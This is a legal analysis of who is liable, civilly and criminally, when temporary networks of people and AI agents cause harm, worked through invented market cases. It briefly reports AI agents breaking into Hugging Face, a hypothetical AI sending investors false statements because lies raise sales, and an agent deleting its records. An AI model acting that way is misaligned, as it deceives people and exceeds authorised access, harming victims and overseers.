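# Who is accountable when short-lived networks of people and AI agents cause harm

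## What accountability law needs and what a short-lived network lacks

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It can book a venue, pay a supplier, hire a person for an afternoon and start further agents to handle parts of the job. When it does this for one task, it creates a short-lived network, a group of people and AI agents that has no legal form of its own and dissolves when the task ends. If the group injures somebody, it may have dissolved before the victim finds a lawyer.

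Tort, the law of civil wrongs, lets a victim claim money from whoever wrongly caused a loss, while criminal law lets the state punish offenders. Under both, a defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human or a recognised body, such as a company, that can owe duties, hold assets and face a lawsuit. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system because it is not a legal person. A claimant must therefore find a person or company answerable for the system, and if there is none, the result is a "liability gap".

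### Users, operators, developers and hired workers

Four kinds of participant can be involved in an AI agent's work. The user is the person or firm whose instruction starts the work. The operator runs the agent and offers it to users. The developer makes the agent or its underlying AI model. A hired worker is a person who takes on a single task, often through an online platform and sometimes at an agent's request. One firm may have several of these roles. For example, a company that builds an agent and uses it to buy stock for its own warehouse is developer, operator and user.

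In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with authority to change the principal's legal position. An auctioneer, for example, can sell a painting on its owner's behalf, and the sale binds the owner. Working from American law, Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that both sides must agree to this relationship, and they argue that current AI agents cannot give genuine agreement. On that view, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, even if it behaves like one.

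The person behind an AI agent can still be accountable for harm it causes. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on accidental harm from AI. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *New statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat what a business's website chatbot tells customers as statements by the business or on its behalf.

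### A one-night street market

An invented case illustrates the difficulties. Ana is a sole trader, so she is personally liable for her business's debts. She asks an AI agent, which a firm runs as a service, to put on a one-night street market. The agent creates AI sub-agents to handle one part of the job each, deals with an outside AI agent whose operator is never identified, and hires two workers through an online platform.

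One worker places a generator and another hangs a canopy, each where instructed. The canopy traps the generator's exhaust, and a visitor suffers carbon monoxide poisoning that leads to $400,000 in losses. The network lasts 36 hours, after which the software deletes the sub-agents.

No participant saw the whole plan. Ana saw her own request and a confirmation, each worker saw one task, and each sub-agent's instructions covered one part. Nobody meant any harm, and either object would have been safe without the other.

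Suppose an ordinary events company had put on the same market and made the same mistake. The visitor's lawyer looks the company up in a public register and finds its legal name and an address for court papers. The woman who hung the canopy is an employee, so her carelessness counts as the company's. The company invited the public in, so it owed them reasonable care. Its files hold a site plan, a rota and the emails of a manager who can give evidence about why the generator was placed there. It has capital, and probably insurance, to pay a claim.

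A claim for damages depends on five things: a legal person whom the claimant can name and serve with papers, conduct that a court can attribute to that person, a duty that the person broke, proof that the breach caused the harm, and assets. The claimant doesn't have to prove the assets in court, but a judgment against someone without any is worth very little. A prosecutor needs much the same things, but with a guilty mind instead of a broken duty for most offences, and somebody to punish instead of assets. The prosecutor must also prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities.

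Some firms are shells with no money, and some keep very poor records. Still, registration, employment, record-keeping and capital tend to bring all five together in one place where an outsider can find them.

### The visitor's claim

**A claimant needs a person to name.** The visitor can name Ana and the firm that operates her agent, and the platform presumably has the two workers' details, but the visitor may be unable to name the operator of the second AI agent. *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a woman injured by a hit-and-run driver. She had the car's registration number, but nobody would say who had been driving, and the insurer believed that its own policyholder was fictitious. She tried to sue the unknown driver.

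The court refused. Deka Chambers (2019) explain that a claimant cannot sue an anonymous and unidentifiable person under a mere description unless the claim can be delivered to them or there is good reason to dispense with delivery. Ms Cameron could still claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which covers victims of untraced drivers (Crown Office Chambers, 2019), but the visitor to the market has no equivalent body to claim from.

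**Attributable conduct.** Vicarious liability makes one person, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another commits, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It is the usual way to hold a solvent defendant liable for a worker's mistake, but it fails at the market for two reasons. First, Gabison and Xian explain that in American law hiring a contractor does not trigger vicarious liability, and that courts decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at the contract and how much control the hirer exercised. The two people at the market each took on one job, so they look a good deal like contractors. Second, at least in England, vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is personally liable. *AI and liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that the Taskforce therefore rules it out for the acts of an AI tool.

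The visitor must then show that the user or the operator was directly at fault. Gabison and Xian identify two ways to do this in American law. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable care, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor it. They think a person's original choice of an AI agent could count as negligent selection, while an AI agent's choice of further agents fits better under negligent supervision. English law also has non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya note that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm they had to guard against, even if using the AI was reasonable. But hospitals and employers have taken charge of particular people, and it is a stretch to say that Ana has taken charge of a passer-by.

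**A duty or a guilty mind.** Ana very likely owes her visitors reasonable care. Whether she broke that duty is harder to decide, because it depends on what a reasonable user of an AI agent would have checked, and there is little settled practice to go by. The Law Commission discusses a similar case, in which an invented domestic robot injures an infant after its makers tested it thoroughly. The makers could hardly argue that the injury was unforeseeable, since the law of negligence covers even small risks and does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. They might still escape liability, because people who took every reasonable precaution have not broken their duty. If Ana also took every reasonable precaution, the injured visitor bears the loss. Slaughter and May describe this as the ordinary position in English law, where the person harmed usually bears the loss if no one was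 at fault.

A guilty mind is even harder to establish. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and the system learns that false statements increase sales. The company commits the relevant offence only if it knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. Knowledge is hard to prove because no employee read the messages, and recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk and unreasonably chose to take it. The company may well have committed no offence, even though the false statements were sent in its name.

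**Causation.** Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The visitor can show that the generator and the canopy were both necessary for the harm. The visitor cannot show which software set the generator's position, whether that software had the canopy's position at the time, or whether the second agent changed the layout.

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, argues that the central problem when several agents cause harm together is that their exchanges typically leave no log, a stored record of instructions, messages and actions. Without one, a plaintiff can hardly show which agent in the chain caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. English law does relax the but-for test where several parties, each in breach of duty, materially contributed to a single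 harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees no objection in principle to using that rule for AI. But the claimant must still prove each party's breach, and the proof would be in the missing log.

**Assets.** Suppose the visitor wins anyway, and the court puts the operator's share of the fault at 20 per cent, Ana's at 30 and each worker's at 25. These shares leave out the operator of the second agent. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares from them. The visitor could collect all $400,000 from the operator, which would then have to seek $320,000 from the other three. If each owed only its own share, and Ana and the workers were judgment-proof, meaning that they had too few assets to pay, the visitor would collect $80,000.

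### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Andreas Matthias anticipated part of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the operator how the machine will behave, and control passes to the operator with that information. A candle's owner is therefore responsible if it burns down the house in normal use, but its manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

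Matthias argued that machines that learn break the traditional way of assigning responsibility. He imagined a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and neither could the building's owner. In Matthias's view, nobody had enough control to be justly responsible, and he called such cases the responsibility gap. He thought society could either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

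Matthias's argument goes too far as a claim about law. He deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, but negligence has never required a defendant to predict the particular accident, as the Law Commission's robot example shows. The Commission adds that a gap in liability need not be a defect, since plenty of harm among humans leads to no liability either. Matthias's argument still identifies a difficulty in establishing breach, because the less anyone can foresee or correct a machine's behaviour, the easier it is for everyone to have behaved reasonably.

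The market would be a hard case even if every agent in it were completely predictable, because the danger came from dividing the work. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson disliked the two standard remedies, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each individual helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly.

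That test suits a ministry, where somebody has usually read the file. It holds almost nobody accountable for the poisoning at the market, because both workers helped cause it without knowing. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply Thompson's phrase to AI. They warn that accountability is hard to trace in large systems of agents and that central oversight may not be possible.

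### What AI agents add to temporary organisations

Groups that form for one job and then disband, such as film crews and disaster response teams, are much older than AI. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues copied the pattern online with a web platform that recruited freelancers into defined roles. They gave each of three project leaders a budget and six weeks. The projects were an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital, a storytelling card game, and a web portal for planning workshops. Automated hiring filled a role in fourteen minutes on average, compared with the roughly three weeks that the researchers cite for a conventional employer. The 93 freelancers completed 639 tasks, and all three projects met their goals.

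A court would have found these groups fairly easy to deal with. Each had a human leader at the top of a hierarchy, and the platform sent finished work and proposed changes up to the next level for review. Midway through the ambulance project, its leader, a medical student, began to worry about American health privacy law. The freelance marketplace had no specialist, so he hired a web security engineer in Cairo to learn the rules and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer. He could raise the question because he could see the whole project, whereas nobody in the market was in a position to ask about the exhaust.

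AI agents make such groups faster to assemble and much larger. Tomašev and colleagues, writing mostly about future networks, note that agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth and may all be copies of one model. A coordinating agent could therefore deal with every participant directly, without the layers of managers that a human organisation needs. People may do only narrow tasks, such as those that require hands. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a single human request that an agent spreads over thousands of sub-agents, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened. Agents can surprise even their makers, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

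When agents make layers of managers unnecessary, they also remove the people lawyers would have called as witnesses. Srinivasan observes that when one agent picks others as it works, no human has chosen the combination that did the work. For the visitor, this is worse than the network's speed or the number of participants, which mainly make an investigation slower and more expensive. A person who knew where both the generator and the canopy were going could have told a court who chose those locations, and might well have been the defendant.

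## Criminal cases on acting together: joint enterprise, conspiracy and the unknowing helper

A prosecutor could do little about the poisoning at Ana's market, because nobody had a guilty mind. In a variation on that case, Ana tells the AI agent to fill the stalls with whatever will sell, and it orders branded handbags from a wholesaler abroad whose messages make clear that the bags are counterfeit. The wholesaler does not know where the bags will go. The agent hires two workers to run the stalls and sends each a price list. Only the agent has both the wholesaler's messages and the plan for the stalls, and it deletes everything the next morning.

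For centuries, courts have punished people who commit crimes together without forming a company, signing a contract or naming their group. They have disagreed about how much each member must have known or intended. This question is important when an AI agent has more information than any of the people involved.

### England and Australia: foresight or intention

English lawyers call these rules joint enterprise, although the phrase has no exact legal meaning. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), the UK Supreme Court's leading decision on the subject, distinguishes a principal, who commits the crime, from an accessory, who assists or encourages it. An accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal. The prosecutor must prove that the accessory intentionally gave help or encouragement, knowing the facts that made the principal's conduct criminal, but need not prove that the two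 agreed on anything or that the help made any difference. If the prosecutor cannot tell which defendant was the principal, it is enough to prove that each was either principal or accessory. Belonging to a group or standing nearby is not enough to make someone an accessory, though it can be evidence of encouragement.

None of this requires an organisation, so it might also apply to a short-lived network. Cases are harder when one member of a group goes further than the others had planned. In *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), three men took knives to a flat in Hong Kong, and a man there died of stab wounds. The Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, held that people who set out together on one crime are guilty of a further crime by one of them if they foresaw that it might happen and carried on, even if they did not intend it.

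The House of Lords confirmed the rule for England in *Powell and English* (1997) but quashed English's murder conviction. He had joined an attack on a police officer with wooden posts, and his companion had pulled out a knife, which the judges thought fundamentally different from anything English had foreseen. Courts then spent years working out which weapons were different enough from what a defendant had foreseen.

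In Leicester in 2011, Ameen Jogee stood outside a house, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his friend confronted a man in the hallway and stabbed him to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that his friend might use the knife to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this direction was wrong and that the law had been mistaken since *Chan Wing-Siu*. Foresight is evidence, sometimes powerful, that a helper intended to assist the further crime, but a jury may still decide that he did not. Lords Hughes and Toulson objected that the old rule made it easier to convict a helper of murder than the killer, who had to intend at least serious injury. A jury at his retrial convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

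Intention can be conditional. Bank robbers may hope not to need their guns, but a jury can still find that they all intended to use them if they met resistance. Ana might be guilty on this basis if she had agreed with a human partner to sell genuine bags and switch to fakes if the genuine ones ran out.

Six months later the High Court of Australia declined to follow *Jogee*. In *Miller v The Queen* (2016), the majority kept the foresight rule, which the court had endorsed in 1995, and thought that parliaments should make any change that large. Justice Gageler dissented. In Australian law, people who embark on a crime together are responsible for its foreseen risks because they joined in it, whereas an ordinary accessory is responsible for contributing to somebody else's crime. Courts in the two countries can therefore reach different verdicts on the same facts, but neither rule helps much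 against the workers on Ana's stalls. The Australian rule depends on an agreement to commit a crime, and two strangers who each accepted a shift from an app have agreed only to sell handbags.

### How often prosecutors use joint enterprise, and where reform stands

Official figures on joint enterprise prosecutions in England and Wales cover only killings and attempted killings. The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS Joint Enterprise National Monitoring Scheme 2024-25* describes a compulsory flag that prosecutors now attach to those cases. In 2025-26, the scheme's second year, they brought 188 such cases against 538 defendants, according to the penal reform charity Howard League (2026). Most defendants were under 25 and almost one in five were children. Black people made up 17.7 per cent of defendants, compared with 4.0 per cent of the population at the 2021 census, though the ethnicity of one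 defendant in five was unknown. The figures don't cover people prosecuted under these rules for selling fakes or committing fraud together, whose cases would be a closer match for a short-lived network.

Most of the pressure for reform is to narrow the law. Felicity Gerry, the barrister who led Jogee's defence, was counsel to the Westminster Commission on Joint Enterprise, which reported in December 2026. Gerry (2026), in *A catalyst for injustice*, says the commission found that prosecutors routinely present peripheral behaviour as assistance or encouragement, because they need not prove a significant contribution. The commission wants Parliament to pass a bill, which Gerry helped to draft, that would limit accessory liability to people who contributed significantly. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *New report calls for reform of joint enterprise laws* also calls for a clearer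 test, and reports 54 homicide cases with three or more defendants in 2024, up from 18 in 1984.

Neither campaign has changed the law yet. The Law Commission's consultation *Law of homicide* (2026), which closed on 30 September, covers the structure of homicide offences. According to Solicitor News' *Law Commission proposes biggest homicide law reform in generations*, the Commission would divide murder into two degrees but does not propose to reform the general law of complicity, and aims to publish its final report in 2028.

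A significant-contribution test would matter for short-lived networks because software can divide a job into so many pieces that nobody's piece is significant. Under the bill, even a worker who knew about the crime might then escape liability. But the campaigners have good reason to worry about a law that catches people who played only a minor role, and hired workers play a minor role in almost everything an AI agent organises.

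### American law: one conspiracy or many

Conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, is an offence in itself, and American federal prosecutors rely on it heavily. The brothers Walter and Daniel Pinkerton dealt in untaxed whiskey. A jury convicted Daniel of tax offences that Walter had committed, although there was no evidence that Daniel took part in them and he was in prison during some of them. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Under that decision, a conspirator is guilty of a crime that another member commits to further the conspiracy, if the crime was within the scope of the plan and reasonably foreseeable as a natural consequence of it.

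This goes further than *Chan Wing-Siu*, which requires that the defendant actually foresaw the crime. Under *Pinkerton*, it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen it. If Ana and the wholesaler had agreed to import fakes, and the wholesaler forged the customs papers, a jury in an American court that follows *Pinkerton* could convict Ana of the forgery without finding that she had thought of it. But the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, rejects the *Pinkerton* rule, as do a number of states.

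The Court decided *Kotteakos v. United States* on the same day as *Pinkerton*, and it limits prosecutors' ability to charge separate conspiracies as one. A broker named Simon Brown had obtained government-backed housing loans for many customers by submitting false applications. He dealt with the customers separately, and most of them had no connection to one another. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate conspiracies. The Court compared the scheme to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim, and reversed the convictions because trying unrelated people together had been unfair to them.

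An agent that hires people one by one produces the same pattern. But Brown was human and guilty himself, so each customer had someone to conspire with. If software replaces him, each spoke leads to a hub that cannot legally agree to anything. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that nobody can conspire with a government informer who secretly means to stop the crime. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English judge held that a man could not conspire with a company when he alone was responsible for its acts, because only one mind was involved. On that reasoning, a user cannot conspire with an AI agent either.

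In a wheel conspiracy, the people on the spokes can belong to a single conspiracy even if they never meet. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), salesmen sold whiskey above the legal price for an owner they could not identify. The Supreme Court treated them as members of one conspiracy because each knew the general scope of the plan and must have known that others had a part in it. Ana's workers can see each other's stalls, so if both knew that the bags were fake, a jury could infer a single conspiracy even if each had dealt only with an app.

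The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) punishes people who run or take part in an "enterprise" through a pattern of listed crimes, including trafficking in counterfeit goods. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), a loose crew stole from banks' night-deposit boxes in several states. A core of regulars brought in others from time to time, and they met before each theft to plan it and assign roles. They had no leader and no long-term plan. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that such a crew could be an enterprise. A group must have a purpose and relationships among its members, and must last long enough to pursue that purpose, but it doesn't need a name, a hierarchy or regular meetings.

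The network may meet *Boyle*'s longevity requirement, because thirty-six hours is long enough to run a one-night market. The relationships between its members are a bigger problem. RICO defines an informal enterprise as a group of individuals, and here only software, which is not an individual, connects them. A prosecutor would also need to prove a pattern of racketeering. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the crimes must be related and must either continue over a substantial period or threaten to continue, and that a few weeks or months with no threat of more is too short. One night of selling fake handbags falls far short of that. The argument would be much stronger if the same people used the same service to hold a market like this every weekend, because they would remain after each network dissolved.

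### Helpers who do not know

People who unknowingly help with a crime are usually not guilty of it, but the person who used them is. If a thief claims to own a neighbour's bicycle and sends a courier to collect it, the thief commits the theft as a principal, even though only the courier touched the bicycle. Lawyers call the courier an "innocent agent", though here the agent is a human, not an AI. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes a criminal law textbook that compares such a helper to a puppet. The same rule covers people who cannot be guilty for other reasons, such as children under ten in England.

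The rule applies only if someone further up the chain had a guilty mind. If Ana ordered the fakes, she is selling them through two innocent workers, even with software between her and them. If she didn't, the workers still resemble innocent agents, but they have no human principal.

Helpers can be guilty without knowing every detail of a crime, but they must know the facts that make it criminal. Hughes and Toulson discuss a case on each point. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder sold a house for £250 more than the law allowed, having taken the extra money in advance. The court quashed the convictions of two partners in the firm of solicitors that handled the sale because they did not know about the extra payment that made it criminal. In *Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to an inn for a paramilitary group. He knew that the others planned a violent attack, and this was enough to convict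 him even though he did not know what form it would take.

An AI agent that sends each worker one narrow instruction tends to put workers in the position of the two solicitors. This can happen even if no one intends to hide a crime, because short instructions are an efficient way to divide up work.

English courts let a jury find that defendants knew something if they deliberately shut their eyes to it, or suspected the truth but did not ask because they did not want it confirmed. The US Supreme Court defined the American version, wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The doctrine applies only if defendants believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

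A stallholder who sells a famous label at a twentieth of the usual price, after being told to leave at once if an inspector appears, is in trouble under either test. Ana's position is less clear. If she switched off the agent's reports on its suppliers because she feared what they contained, that was wilful blindness, but many users would switch them off because they were tired of notifications. People who use AI agents normally don't read what the agents read, so a lack of curiosity proves much less about them than about a shopkeeper who never asked where the stock came from.

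### Krook's analysis of AI agents that hire people

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be guilty if an AI agent planned a crime and hired people to carry it out. Agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a platform Krook describes. In February 2026, an agent posted a job there for someone to meet a man at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The site is opaque and some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that agents can hire people than that they often do.

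Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker in five scenarios: an agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful instruction, a user orders a crime, the user cannot be identified, several users give instructions, and several agents pass work to each other. Of the twenty outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in only one, for the user who orders the crime. In ten others, liability depends on knowledge, intention or negligence, and in the remaining nine Krook finds none.

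The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be guilty of anything. Of the fifteen outcomes that concern people and firms, four end without liability. The outcomes also differ in how common and how troubling they are. Many lawyers would want the law to acquit a user who gave a lawful instruction and had no reason to expect a crime. Krook objects that this leaves the victim without justice and gives nobody a reason to prevent the next case, and proposes stricter liability.

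Krook argues that a user who orders one crime is also liable for a larger crime of the same kind committed by the software, if he foresaw it as possible. Krook cites *Chan Wing-Siu* for this, but *Jogee* replaced that case in 2016. Elsewhere the paper correctly states that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Under current English law, the user's foresight would only be evidence of that intention.

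Accessory liability may be the wrong tool when software commits the larger crime, because the user has no human principal to assist. The user is more like someone who sets a machine running, and must have the guilty mind that the particular offence requires. Theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently, so a vague worry that the agent might overreach would not be enough. Criminal damage requires only recklessness, so a user who foresaw the damage could be guilty of it. Foresight still counts for offences of that kind after *Jogee*.

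Citing a 2006 Law Commission paper, Krook also writes that people who help a user are immune if the user then abandons the crime, unless they encouraged it. The Serious Crime Act 2007 changed that. As Hughes and Toulson explain, it is now an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it, or while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help. The planned crime need not take place. Helpers have a defence if they acted reasonably in the circumstances as they believed them to be. A worker who learned what the job was for and did it anyway could therefore be guilty even if the market never opened.

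### Who is guilty at the counterfeit stalls

**The user.** Ana is in more danger than Krook's table suggests because, unusually for a criminal offence, a prosecutor in England does not have to prove that someone selling counterfeits knew the goods were fake. Under the Trade Marks Act 1994, sellers must instead show that they believed on reasonable grounds that they were not infringing the trade mark. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords upheld that burden, partly because people who trade in branded goods know they should use reputable suppliers and keep records. Ana let software choose an unknown wholesaler and kept no records, but she might still persuade a court that relying on a well-regarded AI agent was reasonable.

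In the United States she would probably avoid conviction, unless a prosecutor could prove wilful blindness, because the federal offence of trafficking in counterfeit goods requires a seller to know that the mark is counterfeit. A conspiracy charge would fail in England too, because the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires at least two parties to an agreement to intend or know the facts that make it criminal, even where the offence itself requires no such knowledge.

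**The operator.** The firm supplied the means of committing the offence by running the agent, but it is an accessory only if it knew that these bags were fake. If it knew, indifference would be no defence. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator noticed that a lorry was overloaded, the driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket that let him drive away. The court convicted the Coal Board, the operator's employer, of assisting the driver's offence.

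The modern equivalent would be an employee who sees an alert about the handbags and lets the job continue. If only the firm's monitoring software flagged them, it is hard to say that the firm knew, since Krook notes that English courts look for a guilty mind among a company's senior people. An operator that reads its alerts therefore risks prosecution in a way that an operator with no monitoring does not, unless the unmonitored operator's ignorance is deliberate.

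The developer knows in a general way that some customers will sell fakes, but it did not intend to help this one and did not know that the market existed. Krook thinks that a developer with no safeguards might be criminally negligent, but also notes that the common law is reluctant to punish omissions. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), a car's owner could be guilty of another person's dangerous driving because he sat beside the driver and could have stopped her. An operator who can watch the job live and stop it is a little like that owner, but a developer who sold access to a model months earlier is not.

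The two hired workers did not buy the stock and never saw the wholesaler's messages, but they sold the bags. The English offence covers anyone who sells counterfeits for their own or someone else's gain, so a stallholder can be a principal without knowing it. Each worker would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking the goods were genuine. Someone who was told the stock was licensed and had no control over where it came from has a better case than Ana.

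It may not feel that way to the worker, who is the easiest person in the network to film, question and charge. Krook makes the same point about cases where nobody can identify the user. The worker may then be the only person the police can find, which gives the police a strong incentive to stretch a charge to cover the worker.

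## Civil cases on shared liability: joint ventures, concerted action and unidentifiable wrongdoers

The visitor poisoned by the generator wants compensation, and a claim for compensation does not require a guilty mind. Tort law has several old rules that make one person pay for what another did, even if the two never formed a company. An article in the Solicitors Journal (2026) found no decided case directly about loss caused by an AI agent, so the best guide to how these rules would treat a short-lived network is how judges have applied them in cases about hospitals, burglars and hunters.

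### Joint enterprise between businesses

In American civil law, joint enterprise makes each member of a group liable for another member's carelessness, even if nobody planned a wrong. The usual definition comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. A comment on its section 491 lists four elements: an agreement, a common purpose, a "community of pecuniary interest" in that purpose, and an equal right to control the enterprise. The agreement can be implied, so the group doesn't need a contract or a name.

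The financial element is harder to meet than it sounds, as the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *St. Joseph Hospital v. Wolff* (2002) shows. After a road accident, Stacy Wolff suffered permanent brain damage in an Austin hospital, where a trainee surgeon had decided not to alert senior doctors to bleeding from her surgical wound. St. Joseph Hospital, in Houston, sponsored his training and ran the programme in Austin with a local foundation of doctors. A jury assessed the losses at $9.5 million and found that St. Joseph and the foundation were in a joint enterprise, and the trial court held St. Joseph liable.

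The Texas Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Both organisations earned money from the programme, St. Joseph through federal payments for its trainees and the foundation by billing patients, but neither shared its income with the other. Sharing the costs was not enough either, because by that test friends who bought a boat together would have a financial purpose. The judges gave the example of a baker who supplies a hot dog stand and does better when the stand does, just as a franchisor does better when its franchisees sell more. Neither has a joint stake in those sales.

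Ana's two workers fail this test on both money and control, because each earned a fee for one job and neither could tell the other where to put anything. The firm that runs Ana's agent looks like the franchisor, even if it takes a percentage of the stalls' takings. Ana had a stake in the takings and a right to decide the layout, but the rule applies only if the venture had another member. The visitor cannot even prove that the second agent's operator was party to an agreement, since nobody knows on what terms the two agents dealt with each other.

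The Texas court also required the financial interest and the right of control to concern the same purpose, because organisations that work together often have several. A claimant therefore cannot prove a joint enterprise by combining a financial interest in one purpose with control over another. The firm controls its software and earns money from running it, but neither fact gives it a share in the market.

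Some states require less. Minnesota does not require a financial interest, according to *Delgado v. Lohmar*, a case about a bird-hunting trip, but each participant must still have an equal right to direct the others' conduct. Kansas has a similar requirement of equal control under *Cullip v. Domann*. Suing in either state would not help the visitor, because the workers take instructions from the AI agent but cannot direct it.

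The rule fits a market that people run together. The Supreme Court of California defines a joint venture as a common business undertaking whose members share profits and losses and have joint control. It can exist for a single project without a formal agreement. If Ana and three other traders had agreed to split the takings and any losses, and to decide the layout by vote, the visitor could probably have collected damages from any of them, even though the group lasted only 36 hours. Claimants have used the closely related idea of partnership by conduct against groups that manage funds on a blockchain.

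### Knowingly helping with somebody else's wrong

Section 876 of the Restatement covers people who share neither profits nor control. As the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) quotes it, the section makes people liable for another person's tort if they acted with that person under a common design, if they knew that the other was breaching a duty and gave substantial assistance or encouragement, or if they gave substantial assistance towards a wrongful result while breaching their own duty to the victim.

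A federal appeals court decided the leading case, *Halberstam v. Welch*, in 1983. Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, who had no job but went out most evenings and came home with jewellery, antiques and precious metals. She kept the books, accepted cheques from his customers in her own name, and recorded payments from buyers but none to suppliers. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. Hamilton was not there and knew nothing about it, but the court held her liable for the death because she knew she was helping a thief and violence is a foreseeable risk of theft.

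The court asked whether Welch had committed a wrong, whether Hamilton was generally aware of her role in an illegal activity, and whether she knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. It used six factors to decide whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, their relationship with the wrongdoer, their state of mind, and how long the help lasted. The case is encouraging for claimants because Hamilton's contribution was routine office work of the kind people now give to AI agents.

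The Supreme Court read *Halberstam* more cautiously in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under an anti-terrorism statute. A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and the family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the Islamic State much like their billions of other users. Knowing that wrongdoers used the service and failing to remove them was not enough, and the family had identified no duty to remove them. The Court added that a weaker showing of either the amount of help or the helper's knowledge requires a stronger showing of the other.

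Nobody aided the poisoning in this sense. The visitor would have to find a person whose wrong the others helped with, but the workers apparently did nothing careless, the AI agent is not a legal person, and nobody knew about the danger. The part of section 876 about helpers who breach their own duty does not require such knowledge, but it still requires a second wrongdoer. If the visitor can prove that the firm was negligent, suing the firm for negligence is simpler.

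Relying on one another is not a common design either. In the California case, the plaintiff, Judith Sindell, alleged that drug companies had relied on each other's tests and imitated each other's marketing, but the Supreme Court of California held that this did not amount to a tacit understanding to leave a drug untested. If the firm's agent and the second agent each assumed that the other had checked the ventilation, their operators are in much the same position as the drug companies.

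The counterfeit handbags are a better fit, because somebody may have known about them. Suppose Ana did order fakes and the brand's owner sues the firm for helping her. The firm would cite *Taamneh*, since it offers the same service to every customer. The owner would answer that less proof of knowledge is needed here because the firm helped more directly than a social network, which mostly carries messages. The firm's software found the wholesaler, hired the staff and sent out the price lists. This is a good argument about the amount of help, but some knowledge is still necessary, and the firm would probably win unless an employee had seen an alert.

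Copyright law now makes it even harder to hold one party liable for another's wrongdoing. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court unanimously found for Cox in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that earlier cases had left room for liability through aiding and abetting.

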